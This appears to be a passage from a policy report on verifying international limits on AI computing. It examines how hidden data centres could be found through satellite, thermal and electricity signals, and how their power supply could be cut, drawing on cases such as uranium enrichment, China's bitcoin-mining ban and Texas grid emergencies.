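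The Federation considers such images much less useful for finding sites without a prior lead, or for tracking activity after construction. Epoch AI's analysts usually start with a news report, a permit or a company statement. When they read that Amazon was building somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched the area for cleared land and recognised the site because its buildings resembled those at an Amazon site in Indiana. They would have fewer such leads for a secret project.

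Some large data centres also lack the usual cooling equipment. Amazon's standard design has no obvious fans outside, yet it can house tens of thousands of AI chips. Epoch AI expects such designs to become less common as chips pack more power into the same space, but for now a site well above 10 MW can lack the most useful visual clue.

### Infrared images

A site's cooling units show how much heat it can remove, but not whether the site is running. Epoch AI estimates that data centres typically use 60 to 80% of their capacity. An infrared image can show which equipment is warm and therefore probably in use.

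SatVu (2025), a company that sells thermal images from space, released a 3.5-metre-resolution image of a large bitcoin-mining site in Rockdale, Texas. The company says the image shows the activity of the cooling systems and substations. This demonstrates that a satellite can observe a known site at work, but not that an analyst could find an unknown one. A thermal image measures surface temperatures, but much of the heat leaves in moving air or water vapour, so converting temperatures into megawatts requires assumptions about the cooling system and the weather.

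The same images could help monitor industrial expansion. DataCentreNews UK reports that SatVu also wants to observe blast furnaces and cement kilns, and that the company says a future group of satellites could pass over a site up to 20 times a day. Heavy industry should be easier to recognise than computing because it also needs ore, fuel and transport. A 1 GW complex producing about 1,700 tonnes of machinery a day would have to bring in at least as much material.

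Governments already use infrared satellites to detect missile launches by their hot exhaust. They could detect space launches the same way, even when the launches need too little energy to stand out in a country's power use. They would still have to find out what the rockets were carrying.

### Electricity records

Data centres tend to draw power day and night, while most commercial buildings use much less when people go home. A utility can therefore search its records for large loads that hardly vary.

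Besides smelters and paper mills, Koopmanschap and Barten list chip factories, chemical plants and large hospitals as customers with such loads. The United States alone has 137 known cryptocurrency mines, with a combined capacity of about 10.3 GW and as much as 500 MW at a single site. Each of these facilities would need a further check to rule out AI.

Comparing the load with the size of the building would remove many of these candidates. An office might use about 20 W per square metre on average, compared with 5,000 W for Koopmanschap and Barten's 10 MW data centre. But the comparison would not distinguish an AI site from a cryptocurrency mine, whose machines are packed just as tightly, so inspectors would probably have to go inside.

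Other sensors can help confirm a suspicion. Vibration from fans and compressors might reveal an underground facility, for example, but the instruments have to be close to it, so analysts would need to know roughly where to look first.

### The detection floor

The detection floor is the size below which a method can no longer distinguish a facility from ordinary buildings. For satellite images, the usual estimate is 10 MW, or about 10,000 H100-equivalents, and it comes largely from one test.

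In 2025 the AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer built an image classifier to detect data centres in satellite pictures. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it identified every data centre in its sample above 10 MW but missed all four below that size, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW.

Four misses are weak evidence, because a classifier that normally found half of such sites would still miss all four about one time in sixteen. The sample also had no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the floor could lie anywhere in that range. The perfect score above 10 MW is also hard to interpret, because Koopmanschap and Barten do not say how many larger sites there were. If there were 20, a classifier that normally missed one site in ten would still find them all about 12% of the time.

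They also give no false alarm rate, which could matter more in a real search. If a government scanned 50,000 buildings and the classifier wrongly flagged 1% of them, inspectors would have 500 false leads to investigate, perhaps to find one hidden site. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the 10 MW figure rests on a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller facilities.

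A change in the type of cooling independently supports a floor near 10 MW, because cooling towers become economical only above 5 to 10 MW. The table shows what Koopmanschap and Barten expect outsiders to see at three sizes. The counts of data centres come from a 2023 study by Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim.

| Size | What is visible | Where similar equipment is common | Data centres at least this large |
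|---|---|---|---|
| 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers beside a building of about 2,000 m² | Much larger buildings: 43% of American commercial buildings above 18,500 m² have a cooling tower, against 3% of the rest | 335 to 1,325 |
| 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers on a roof or concrete pad | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets and mid-sized offices | Between about 1,325 and 30,000 |
| 100 kW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning units | 43% of American commercial buildings | 10,000 to 30,000 |

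A few hundred to about 1,300 sites would be few enough to inspect. But the estimate has only a 70% confidence interval, probably missed many Chinese and company-owned data centres, and predates much of the recent building boom. With a threshold of 100 kW, inspectors would face tens of thousands of data centres and millions of other businesses that use similar amounts of electricity.

All this assumes that nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten think that a determined state could make a cluster of any size harder to detect, and that nobody can fully rule out hidden clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they consider one at the top of that range difficult to conceal. Their upper limit for a single hidden cluster is about a million chips, roughly the number with no known owner. A cluster that size would need around 1 GW.

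### How much capacity outsiders have found

Epoch AI's public database shows roughly how much outsiders can find without secret intelligence. In late 2026 it covered 96 sites with 15.1 GW of power for computing, or 19.6 GW including cooling and other equipment. Epoch AI estimates that these sites hold 46% of the world's AI computing capacity. The figure was 15% in November 2025, when 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* described the project.

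Tripling the share in about a year is impressive for a small research group, especially since the total was growing quickly. But the 90% confidence interval for the 46% estimate runs from 30% to 79%. If the remaining computing uses power at the same rate, sites outside the database account for about 18 GW. The interval puts that figure between about 4 and 35 GW, and even 4 GW would be enough for a very large project.

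Most of that capacity is probably missing because Epoch AI gives priority to large sites and mostly excludes those that opened before 2024, not because it is hidden. The average site in the database draws about 200 MW, twenty times the detection floor of 10 MW, so the project has not really tested how well outsiders can find sites near that floor. A government with more analysts, better images and access to permits should do better, although the operators it was looking for would not want to be found.

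Baker and colleagues treat satellite images as a supplement to more robust methods, such as whistleblowers, interviews with staff and sensors attached to the chips. Images can show a large site, but not what its chips are doing or who is using them. Even when a data centre is well documented, the public often doesn't know which AI company rents it.

### How long the signal lasts

A project that is easy to detect today may become much harder to detect as chips and algorithms improve. If the power needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor f each year, the time before a project that starts at power P shrinks to a detection floor F is

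t = ln(P/F) ÷ ln f

Scher and Thiergart's estimates for chips and algorithms together imply that the power needed falls by a factor of 4.8 a year, or 9.6 if the yearly factor for algorithms is twice as large. The two slower rates in the table use Epoch AI's lower figure for chips, one with better algorithms and one without. The floor is 10 MW throughout.

| Yearly fall in power needed | Starts at 100 MW | Starts at 1 GW | Starts at 10 GW |
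|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times (better chips only) | 6.8 years | 13.7 years | 20.5 years |
| 4.2 times | 1.6 years | 3.2 years | 4.8 years |
| 4.8 times | 1.5 years | 2.9 years | 4.4 years |
| 9.6 times | 1.0 years | 2.0 years | 3.1 years |

At the two faster rates, the power needed for a 1 GW project would fall to the 10 MW detection floor in about two to three years. New satellites that lowered the floor to 1 MW would add only 1.0 to 1.5 years. Slowing algorithmic progress would help much more. If it stopped and only chips improved, the project would stay detectable for almost 14 years.

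The calculation assumes that the violator needs a fixed level of ability and has a fixed time to reach it. A patient violator could train for longer on less power, and so would reach the floor sooner. The figures do not apply to projects that want as much computing as possible. They also depend on current trends continuing, and a restraint regime could prevent that by discouraging research.

### What happened with uranium enrichment

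Nuclear arms control has already lost an energy signal of this kind. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope a uranium bomb needs. The main method in the early Cold War was gaseous diffusion, in which compressors force uranium gas through thousands of porous barriers. It took so much electricity that by the mid-1950s the American plants were using roughly a tenth of the country's supply.

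Western analysts could therefore use electricity to estimate how much enriched uranium the Soviet Union was producing. "The Decryption of a Picture" (1967), by Henry Lowenhaupt of the CIA, describes one such effort. In 1958 a Soviet magazine published a photograph of the control room for the Urals power grid. Analysts used the diagram on the control room's wall and other information about power stations and lines to work out how much electricity was reaching the region's nuclear sites.

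Gas centrifuges, which separate the isotopes by spinning the gas at very high speed, made this far less useful. Engineers measure enrichment in separative work units, or SWU. Diffusion needs about 2,400 kWh per SWU, while modern centrifuges need about 50. Enough uranium for one simple bomb takes roughly 5,000 SWU, so the average power needed to produce it in a year is:

| Method | Energy for one bomb | Average power over a year |
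|---|---|---|
| Gaseous diffusion | 12 GWh | 1.4 MW |
| Modern centrifuges | 0.25 GWh | 29 kW |

The actual difference in visibility was larger, because diffusion plants had to be enormous to work economically, while a centrifuge plant can be small. The physicist R. Scott Kemp argues in "The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes" (2014) that states can build basic centrifuges without much foreign help, and that small centrifuge plants are hard to detect.

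The change from diffusion to centrifuges, which the Soviet Union began in the 1960s, also made electricity data misleading. An analyst who knew how much power a plant used but assumed it still relied on diffusion could underestimate its output by a factor of nearly 50. The same problem would arise if a state secretly developed a much more efficient way to train AI models. Its electricity use could stay within an agreed limit while its systems became far more capable than others expected.

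Inspectors could still find enrichment by accounting for nuclear material, following purchases of specialised parts and using informants. An Iranian opposition group publicly revealed the centrifuge site at Natanz in 2002. Nuclear control remained possible without the electricity signal, but it had to rely more on access and human sources. The move from large diffusion plants to industrial centrifuges took roughly two decades. If AI training became 4.8 times more efficient each year, it would be 50 times more efficient after two and a half years.

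### Solar power is hard to conceal at large scale

Generating power on site avoids utility records, but the generators may be easier to see than the machines they supply. At Colossus 1, xAI had permits for 15 temporary gas turbines. In April 2025, local campaigners commissioned a flight that photographed 35 turbines at the site. After complaints, the company began removing the extra turbines.

Solar power needs much more space. Binder's film delivers about 40 W per square metre on average, so a steady gigawatt requires 25 square kilometres of panels. Ordinary panels need a similar area, plus gaps between the rows. Batteries for the night take up more space.

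A data centre that ran on its own solar power would be harder to disconnect, but the panels would make it easier to see. Even a 10 MW site would need 0.25 square kilometres of panels, about 125 times the footprint of the building. In free satellite images with ten-metre pixels, the panels would cover 2,500 pixels and the building about 20.

Solar farms are easy to see, but there are so many that analysts would have to find out where a farm's electricity goes before treating it as suspicious. A large farm with no line to the public grid and a heavily cooled building beside it would deserve attention. Analysts would learn much less from a farm connected to the grid, because the project could be using its power hundreds of kilometres away. The main evidence would then again be the buildings and the utility's records.

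### Splitting a project among many sites

A violator that splits its computing among many sites can split its power supply too. Dividing 1 GW would take more than 100 sites of just under 10 MW, 1,000 sites of 1 MW, or 10,000 sites of 100 kW. The solar panels would still cover 25 square kilometres in total, but each 100 kW site would need only about 2,500 square metres of them, which could fit on a warehouse roof.

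Dividing ordinary AI work among sites is fairly easy when each chip or small group of chips can answer requests independently. Training one large model is harder because the machines have to keep combining what they have learned, usually after every step. If a model has 10 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) of two bytes each, and a step lasts ten seconds, each site would have to send about 20 gigabytes per step, an average of 16 gigabits per second.

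Researchers have found ways to train models with much less frequent communication between groups of machines. In "DiLoCo" (2023), Arthur Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind let each group train for hundreds of steps before the groups combined their results. With eight groups, the method performed as well as ordinary training with 500 times less communication. In the example above, this would reduce the average data rate to 32 megabits per second, which a home internet connection can carry.

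In 2024 the company Prime Intellect used a related method to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on machines spread across three continents. At its peak the run used 14 servers, each with eight H100s, which together need a little over 100 kW. Training took about 6 × 10²² operations, around 6% of the limit in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty. The run showed that machines far apart can train a useful model, but not that hundreds of sites could train a frontier model without serious losses in speed or quality.

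Scher and Thiergart consider this a major reason to track chips instead of relying on searches for hidden data centres, and warn that inspectors may need to monitor even fairly small sites. They also suggest limiting how much data can enter or leave each group of chips, so that the group can answer requests but cannot efficiently take part in a larger training run. Such limits would work only on chips the regime already knows about.

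Dispersal also burdens the violator, because each additional site needs equipment, maintenance and people who might talk. If each of 100 sites had a 5% chance of discovery, and these chances were independent, the chance that all of them would escape notice would be 0.6%. At a 1% chance for each site, it would be 37%. A single discovery might lead investigators to the others through shared owners or network connections, but only if they realised that the small, ordinary-looking computer room they had found was part of something larger.

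Network traffic could be another clue. Traffic between chips in one building stays inside, but spreading the chips across sites moves some of it onto lines that others might monitor. However, low-communication training also reduces this traffic, and encryption would hide its content.

Self-expanding industry would be much harder to disperse than computing, because its sites have to exchange metal and parts instead of data. A network of factories producing 1,700 tonnes of machinery a day would need thousands of deliveries each month.

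### Waste heat from the largest projects

The physicist Freeman Dyson applied the argument from heat to an extreme case in "Search for Artificial Stellar Sources of Infrared Radiation" (1960). He reasoned that a growing civilisation might eventually capture nearly all the light of its star. It would still have to release the same amount of energy as heat, or its structures would keep getting hotter. Astronomers could therefore search for other civilisations by looking for objects that emit as much energy as a star, but mostly in infrared.

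The temperature follows from the size of the structure. If it surrounds a star of power L at a distance R, and radiates all the heat from its outer surface, then

L = 4πR²σT⁴

where σ is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant, which relates the temperature of a surface to the heat it radiates. For the Sun and a shell at twice the Earth's distance, as in Dyson's example, T is about 278 kelvin, or 5 °C. A surface at that temperature radiates most strongly at a wavelength of about 10 micrometres. The Earth's atmosphere lets much of this through, so Dyson thought that existing telescopes could begin the search.

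A project that used a large share of the Sun's output therefore could not hide from anyone in the solar system, however efficient its machines were. But a restraint regime would need to notice the project long before it grew that large. The first square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury in Armstrong and Sandberg's plan would be far too small for today's telescopes on Earth to distinguish. Other powers would need to have a spacecraft near Mercury or detect the launches that delivered the panels.

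## Who can cut the power

Whether other powers can switch off a forbidden project once they find it depends on where its energy comes from and who owns the equipment that delivers it. The Stargate data centre that Crusoe is developing for OpenAI at Abilene, Texas, for example, has two power supplies. Michael Thomas reports in *Bypassing the Grid*, his mid-2026 survey of data centres with their own power plants, that ten gas turbines on the site can produce 360 MW. The site is also expanding its connection to the public grid, and once that connection proves reliable, the turbines can become a backup.

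### From the gas field to the chip

Gas for the turbines comes from many wells, passes through processing plants and travels along a main pipeline before it enters the branch line to the site. If producers closed a few wells, the others would still supply the data centre. Closing enough wells to cut off the site would also deprive homes and power stations of fuel, whereas closing a valve on the branch line would mainly affect the site.

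If one power station on the grid stops, others usually make up for it, and a shortage too large for them to cover would affect every customer. Breakers at the site's own substation can disconnect just that site. Beyond the substation, the switches belong to the operator, so an outsider would need the operator's cooperation, a legal order or force to use them.

The times in the table are typical for such equipment, not measurements at Abilene.

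| Link | Who could interrupt it | How fast | Who else would lose supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas wells and processing plants | Producers or a state regulator | Hours to days | Homes, factories and power stations on the same pipelines |
| Main pipeline | Pipeline company | Hours, as the gas already in the pipe runs down | The same customers |
| Branch line to the site | Pipeline company | Minutes | Usually nobody |
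| Power stations on the grid | Their owners | Minutes to hours | Possibly everyone, if enough of them stop |
| Transmission line and substation | Grid operator and local utility | Seconds to minutes | Nobody, if they serve only the site |
| On-site turbines and batteries | The site's operator | Seconds to minutes | Nobody |
| Breakers inside the building | The operator or its tenant | Seconds | Nobody outside the building |

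An authority that opened only the grid breakers at Abilene would leave 360 MW of turbines running, enough to power more than 400,000 H100-equivalents at the efficiency of Colossus 2. To stop the turbines, the authority would also have to close the gas valve. Batteries might then keep part of a site running for a while. Meta's planned data centre at Bowling Green, Ohio, will have 678 MWh of batteries, which could deliver their maximum of 339 MW for two hours.

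Two hours is plenty of time to save the results of a long training run, though not enough to finish it. A trillion-parameter model stored at two bytes per parameter takes up 2 terabytes, which a 100-gigabit-per-second connection can copy to another site in under three minutes. Anyone who wanted to contain a model would need to cut the network before the power.

### How far large users are leaving the grid

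Thomas runs Cleanview, a company that tracks power projects. In June 2026 he counted 59 American data centres that planned to generate about 90 GW behind the meter, over a quarter of all planned data-centre capacity in the country. Developers had only announced 60% of the capacity and had permits for another 36%. A further 1.2% was being installed, and 2.2%, or about 2 GW, was running.

The total had reached 97 GW by August, according to Khaleej Times' *AI's hunger for power sparks US private gas plant boom* (2026). By October Cleanview was tracking more than 100 gas plants for data centres, and it reported that operating capacity had nearly doubled since June and capacity under construction had roughly quadrupled. Those multiples imply a little under 4 GW operating and a little over 4 GW under construction, together still less than a tenth of the total.

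BloombergNEF made a separate worldwide count in March. Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Plan to Boost On-Site Gas Power 57-Fold, BNEF Says* (2026) gives 2 GW in operation and about 114 GW planned, including 7.5 GW under construction. The construction figure is much higher than Cleanview's for June, perhaps because the two firms define "under construction" differently. Thomas gets 7.8 GW when he includes power plants whose generators have not arrived but whose data centres are under construction.

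Developers power data centres off the grid mainly to open them sooner. A grid connection in northern Virginia can take seven years, and Thomas estimates that an AI data centre earns $10 million to $12 million a year for each megawatt. Vantage, a developer there, trucked in eight gas turbines and has run a data centre entirely on them since September 2025. Thomas (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that Amazon will build a campus in West Texas with up to 7.65 GW of gas generation and, at first, no grid connection. Microsoft will buy power from a 2.67 GW plant in the same region. Argus Media says that plant will also start without a grid connection.

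Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has reportedly joined them. Cybernews' *SpaceX and Anthropic are turning to gas to power AI* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that the company took over orders for 1.7 GW of Caterpillar generators in late September for about $3.4 billion. Anthropic and the seller declined to comment, but the seller's bank disclosed a $3.4 billion sale to "a frontier AI lab".

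Many of these sites plan to join the grid later. A utility could then cut off their grid power, but it would have less control over them than over sites that rely on the grid, because the operator could return to its own generators.

Smaller plants can be inconspicuous. Scale Datacenters is building a 100 MW gas plant near the centre of Oklahoma City, and its chief executive told state lawmakers that "you would never know that it's there". KGOU's *Oklahoma City data center campus invests in off-grid power plant* adds that the company imported used generators from Bulgaria, which let it avoid the wait for new ones. Regulators do know about the plant, because the company had to apply for air permits, which the state environment department was still reviewing. A government running a secret project could exempt itself from the permit requirement.

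### What an on-site gas plant still needs

A plant that turns 40% of its fuel's energy into electricity burns 2.5 GW of gas for each gigawatt it delivers. Supplying that by road would take more than 200 tankers of liquefied gas a day, and a month's reserve would weigh about 130,000 tonnes, nearly two full loads for a large gas carrier. A gigawatt site therefore needs a pipeline, and whoever runs the pipeline can cut off its fuel. A 100 MW site would need only about 20 tankers a day, which is awkward but possible.

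The same government usually has authority over both the pipeline company and the data centre. No foreign government could cut off the gas at Abilene, since the United States produces its own. A project in a country that depends on imported gas would be more exposed, at least until it found another supplier.

Permits give local authorities some power over these plants before they open. New Mexico blocked a pipeline meant to fuel a 2.45 GW plant for OpenAI and Oracle, and Thomas expects the project to miss its 2027 target. In New Jersey, the cloud company Nebius has struggled to get an air permit for a 400 MW gas plant it needs to fulfil most of a $17.4 billion contract with Microsoft. But states compete for this business, and Ohio now approves on-site plants within 45 days, without a public hearing.

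Permits are less effective when a company runs turbines before settling whether it needs a permit. The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, has sued xAI, alleging that it unlawfully ran turbines in Mississippi to power its Memphis data centres. The maker of one trailer-mounted turbine says it takes about two weeks to install, whereas a lawsuit can take years.

The few firms that make the largest turbines could refuse a buyer, but developers have mostly stopped waiting for their turbines. Only one project in Thomas's survey plans to use them on site. Others have ordered piston engines, fuel cells and reconditioned engines from Boeing 747s. One developer spent $1.25 billion on turbines from Boom Supersonic, an aircraft company that had never sold a generator. This variety makes it harder to block a purchase, although nearly all the equipment burns gas and needs a steady supply of spare parts.

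A site powered by its own solar panels and batteries needs neither gas nor an air permit, so neither can be used to cut its power. Officials could refuse planning permission for the panels, but after construction they could not stop the supply from outside the site.

*The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, says that solar and storage projects elsewhere in Texas will supply the Abilene site alongside its own turbines. Unlike on-site solar, that power travels over the grid and has to pass through the substation, where the utility can cut it off. For now nearly all on-site plants burn gas, even where the developer promises renewables later. Elon Musk, whose companies SpaceX and Tesla are expanding their solar capacity, said in August that they would still need gas for several years.

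### Texas learns to cut individual sites

A grid operator can cut off a very large load in an emergency. During a severe cold spell in February 2021, frozen equipment and fuel shortages took an average of 34,000 MW of generation in Texas out of service for more than two days. *February 2021 Cold Weather Grid Operations* (2021), by the staff of FERC, the federal energy regulator, describes how ERCOT, which runs most of the state's grid, ordered utilities to cut as much as 20,000 MW of load to prevent a total collapse. That cut was slightly larger than the combined power of all 96 AI sites in Epoch AI's database.

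Utilities cut power crudely, by switching off whole circuits. They planned to rotate the outages so that nobody went without power for long, but they had to keep so much switched off that rotation became difficult. More than 4.5 million people lost power, some for four days, and FERC (2021) attributes numerous deaths to the loss of electricity. The cuts also hit gas wells and processing plants that nobody had listed as critical, which reduced the fuel supply to the power stations that Texas was trying to restart.

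Texas has since made it easier to cut power to individual large customers. The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6*, which became law in June 2025, requires utilities to have a procedure for curtailing a large new customer during such an emergency, and to install any equipment the procedure needs before connecting the customer. The rule covers sites that take power directly from the high-voltage network and connect after 31 December 2025, with exceptions for gas facilities and other critical industry.

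The law is too weak to guarantee that a computation stops, because its purpose is to relieve the grid. In an emergency, ERCOT may tell customers with enough backup generation either to use less power or to run on their own generators, and the second option leaves the chips running. Thomas suggests that the law may also have encouraged developers in Texas to build their own plants, which would put some of the largest customers beyond the state's new ability to cut their power.

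In August 2026 Texas Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of data centres' power, water, finances and ownership, and halted further approvals for them to connect to the grid until it was complete. Customers had asked to connect about 474 GW, more than five times the state's record demand, and data centres accounted for around 90% of new requests. In a letter quoted in E&E News' *Texas governor puts data center grid approvals on hold*, Abbott wrote that any project that broke the rules "must be denied connection to the Texas grid".

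Regulators eased the halt within three weeks. On 20 August, they allowed ERCOT to keep processing applications under modified procedures while the audit continued, according to the law firm Pillsbury. In September, Abbott extended the halt to environmental permits, which on-site gas plants need even if they never join the grid. After campaigners noticed that some construction permits were still going through, the environmental agency shut down its automated filing system and required paper forms, according to La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*.

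Abbott lost re-election on 3 November, and the agency resumed normal reviews later that month. FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause* cites a report that SpaceX soon received an air permit for a $24 billion data centre. The incoming governor, Gina Hinojosa, has promised her own moratorium.

KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026) reports that by early December 95% of the projects had answered the audit's survey of more than 250 questions. But only six of more than 400 had agreed to let ERCOT publish their individual answers.

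### Kazakhstan's unregistered miners

Governments have more experience of cutting off power to bitcoin miners than to AI companies. Miners run specialised computers day and night, competing to solve numerical puzzles that earn them new coins.

Many bitcoin miners moved to Kazakhstan when China expelled them in 2021. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance put Kazakhstan's share of the world's bitcoin mining at 18% that August. The country was soon short of electricity. Officials estimated that registered miners were using about 600 MW and that unregistered ones might be using twice as much.

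In late January 2022 the national grid operator cut off the registered miners, which was easy because it knew where they were. Shutting down the unregistered miners, who probably used more power, took longer and required police work as well as access to the grid. By mid-March the government said that 106 illegal sites had closed, about half of them voluntarily after the crackdown began. Some had well-connected owners, which may help explain how they had obtained so much electricity.

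### China's ban on bitcoin mining

China's ban on cryptocurrency mining is the closest test so far of whether a government can eliminate a whole category of computing by controlling electricity. The central government announced a crackdown in May 2021, and the main mining provinces followed with their own orders. On 18 June, Sichuan told its power companies to cut off 26 suspected mining projects within two days.

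| Date | China's estimated share of world bitcoin mining | Source |
|---|---|---|
| September 2019 | 75% | Cambridge centre |
| May 2021 | 44% | Cambridge centre |
| July and August 2021 | 0% | Cambridge centre |
| September 2021 | 22% | Cambridge centre |
| January 2022 | 21% | Cambridge centre |
| October 2025 | 14% | Hashrate Index |

Cambridge's estimate of zero is almost certainly wrong. Cambridge estimates where mining happens from the internet addresses of miners in a few cooperating pools, which combine their members' computing and share the rewards. A miner in China can appear to be elsewhere by connecting through a server abroad. The Cambridge researchers doubted that a fifth of the world's mining had returned to China within a month. They thought it more likely that many miners had carried on in secret, hiding their location at first and then becoming less careful.

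Other evidence shows that much of the equipment did stop. The computing power of the entire bitcoin network, which anyone can estimate without knowing where the machines are, fell by 38% in June 2021, close to China's share before the ban. The large farms on the public grid therefore seem to have shut down within weeks, as Sichuan's order would suggest. Much of their equipment then went abroad, and by December the network had regained all its lost computing power.

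The machines that stayed or came back have been much harder to remove. Reuters reported in November 2025 that mining was growing again in China. It cited industry trackers' estimates of China's share of the world total, 14% from Hashrate Index and 15 to 20% from CryptoQuant. The world total had grown several times over since 2021, so 14% was roughly twice as much computing as China had before the ban. If the machines used 20 to 30 joules per trillion calculations, as recent models do, they would need 3 to 4 GW. This estimate also depends on uncertain location data, but even half that would be a lot of electricity for a banned activity.

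Small miners could avoid detection by spreading machines among ordinary buildings or by buying power directly from small hydroelectric stations that fed little into the public grid. But concealment probably explains only part of the revival. Reuters found miners in Xinjiang using electricity that the region could not send elsewhere, and local sellers gain from such customers. The 14% therefore reflects mining that the authorities either missed or tolerated, and nobody outside China can tell how much was missed and how much was tolerated.

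Cryptocurrency mining is also unusually easy to disperse, because each machine draws only about 3 kW, earns money on its own and exchanges very little data. Training a large AI model is harder to split among sites, so a ban on it should be easier to enforce than China's ban on mining. Systems that only answer requests can be dispersed more like miners. China has strong control over its grid and removed the large mining sites quickly, but four years later it still had gigawatts of mining at sites that were small or that it had left alone.

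### Backup power and essential services

Large data centres have backup power because the grid occasionally fails. In July 2024 a fault on a power line in northern Virginia caused about 1,500 MW of data-centre load to switch to backup supplies within two minutes. The machines could keep working, but the grid suddenly had more power than its customers were using, and operators had to lower the voltage. An authority that disconnected several gigawatt sites without warning could cause the same problem on a larger scale, so even an urgent cut needs some coordination with grid operators.

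Backup generators commonly have enough diesel for a day or two. After that, a 1 GW site would need about 6 million litres a day, or some 200 tanker loads, which police could stop at the gate. Long power cuts are therefore much more effective than short ones. A training run also survives an interruption, because the software regularly saves its progress and can resume from the last save. A three-day cut delays the work by about as long as the chips are off.

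Benevolent_Rain's worry about essential services sharing a site with a dangerous system is realistic. In September 2025, a battery fire at a government data centre in Daejeon, South Korea, led officials to shut down 647 public systems, including some that the postal and emergency services used. Restoring them took weeks. A regime could forbid shared sites above a certain size, but cloud companies would resist because they save money by running many customers' work on the same machines.

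### Abuse of the switch

Officials who can disconnect a building tend to find other uses for that ability. During the Covid pandemic, the mayor of Los Angeles authorised the city to cut water and power to houses that hosted large parties, and in August 2020 the city cut off a house in the Hollywood Hills. Many residents probably approved, but nobody had designed the city's electricity supply to enforce rules on gatherings. If a law let officials cut off computing sites in an emergency, they could likewise come to use it against newspapers or political opponents.

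A cut-off between states can also hurt countries that have no part in the dispute. When Russia and Ukraine quarrelled over gas prices in January 2009, deliveries through Ukraine stopped for almost two weeks, leaving parts of south-eastern Europe short of heating. Outsiders may also gain control of the cut-off equipment. In December 2015 hackers took over the control systems of three Ukrainian electricity companies and opened their breakers remotely, leaving about 225,000 customers without power for several hours. Equipment that let a regime disconnect every large computing site from one control room would be a very attractive target.

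Requiring a technician at the substation and a second authority's consent would make both kinds of misuse harder, but cutting the power would then take hours rather than seconds. The delay matters if an AI system is attacking other computers, but it hardly matters for a project that needs months of power to finish.

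## Whether future power will come from few large plants or many small ones

Most of the switches that could stop a project are at a large plant, a pipeline or a substation. A restraint regime could list and watch all the power stations if electricity came mainly from a few thousand large ones, but such a list would be much less useful if it came from hundreds of millions of solar panels, or from reactors small enough to fit in a warehouse.

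Boilers, turbines and reactors usually get cheaper per watt as they get bigger. Doubling a vessel's dimensions gives it eight times the volume but only four times the surface to lose heat through, and a large plant needs no more control rooms than a small one. A solar panel, however, works equally well on a roof or in a field of ten million. Grouping panels together saves on labour, land and transformers, but the technology doesn't require it.

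### How a fusion plant would work

Fusion could pull electricity generation back towards large plants. Most designs would fuse two heavy forms of hydrogen, deuterium and tritium, at more than 100 million °C:

D + T → helium-4 (3.5 MeV) + neutron (14.1 MeV)

An MeV is a unit of energy for single particles. The neutron carries off four fifths of the energy and heats a thick blanket of material around the reaction chamber. A coolant carries away the heat, which drives a turbine as in a coal plant.

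Tritium barely exists in nature, because half of any stock decays in about 12 years. A fusion plant would have to make its own by letting the neutrons strike lithium in the blanket:

neutron + lithium-6 → tritium + helium-4

Each reaction uses one tritium nucleus and releases one neutron, so the plant would run short of tritium if even a few neutrons were lost. Designers therefore add lead or beryllium, which can release two neutrons when one hits them.

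No solid wall can hold fuel this hot, so a tokamak, the most common design, uses magnets to confine it in a doughnut-shaped chamber. Another method is to compress a small fuel pellet with lasers so fast that it burns before it flies apart.

Physicists measure progress by Q, the ratio of the energy fusion releases to the energy that heats the fuel. A power plant needs a Q well above 1. Suppose its heaters deliver half the electricity they use to the fuel, and its turbine turns 40% of the heat into electricity. Each megawatt of heating then takes two megawatts of electricity, and the plant gets back 0.4 × (Q + 1) megawatts. It breaks even at Q = 4, not counting the electricity its magnets and pumps use.

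### Which inputs others could withhold

The American company Commonwealth Fusion Systems is designing a tokamak called ARC. It said in June that ARC would turn about 1.1 GW of fusion power into 400 MW of electricity for the grid (Commonwealth Fusion Systems, 2026). The fuel quantities in the table follow from the energy of the reaction, assuming the plant runs all year.

| Input | What a plant like ARC would need | Could outsiders withhold it? |
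|---|---|---|
| Deuterium | 41 kg a year, the amount in about 1,200 tonnes of water | No |
| Lithium-6 | About 120 kg a year, plus the first filling of the blanket | Partly |
| Tritium | Probably a few kilograms to start, then 62 kg a year that it makes itself | Yes, for the first plants |
| Magnets | Large superconducting coils | Yes, before delivery |
| Cooling | Equipment to remove about 700 MW of heat | Hardly, but it is easy to see |

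Ordinary lithium is widely available, but only about 7.6% of it is lithium-6, and some blankets need a much higher share. *Proliferation Risks of Magnetic Fusion Energy*, a 2012 paper by the Princeton physicists Glaser and Goldston, models a larger plant, with 2.66 GW of fusion power, whose blanket system contains 10,000 tonnes of a lead-lithium mixture. About 60 tonnes of that would be lithium, nine tenths of it lithium-6. Thermonuclear weapons also use lithium-6, so governments already restrict its sale. But the United States learned to separate it on a large scale in the 1950s, and other industrial states could do the same.

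Tritium is a better chokepoint at first. The world's civilian stock is probably around 25 to 30 kg, most of it a by-product of Canadian-designed heavy-water reactors. A fusion plant like ARC would burn 25 kg in five months if it bred no tritium itself. The stock's owners could refuse to sell a new plant the tritium it needs to start, but once several countries had working fusion plants, any of them could supply new plants.

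The need for tritium could also slow the spread of fusion. Glaser and Goldston's model plant would burn about 150 kg of tritium a year, and they allow a margin of 1 to 2%, or roughly 1.5 to 3 kg, for starting new plants. If a new plant needed 5 kg, an existing one would take about two to three and a half years to produce it. A fleet that grew only on its own tritium could double no faster than that, even if robots could build the plants in a month. A blanket that bred more tritium would shorten the wait, and an operator might start a plant on deuterium alone and build up tritium slowly.

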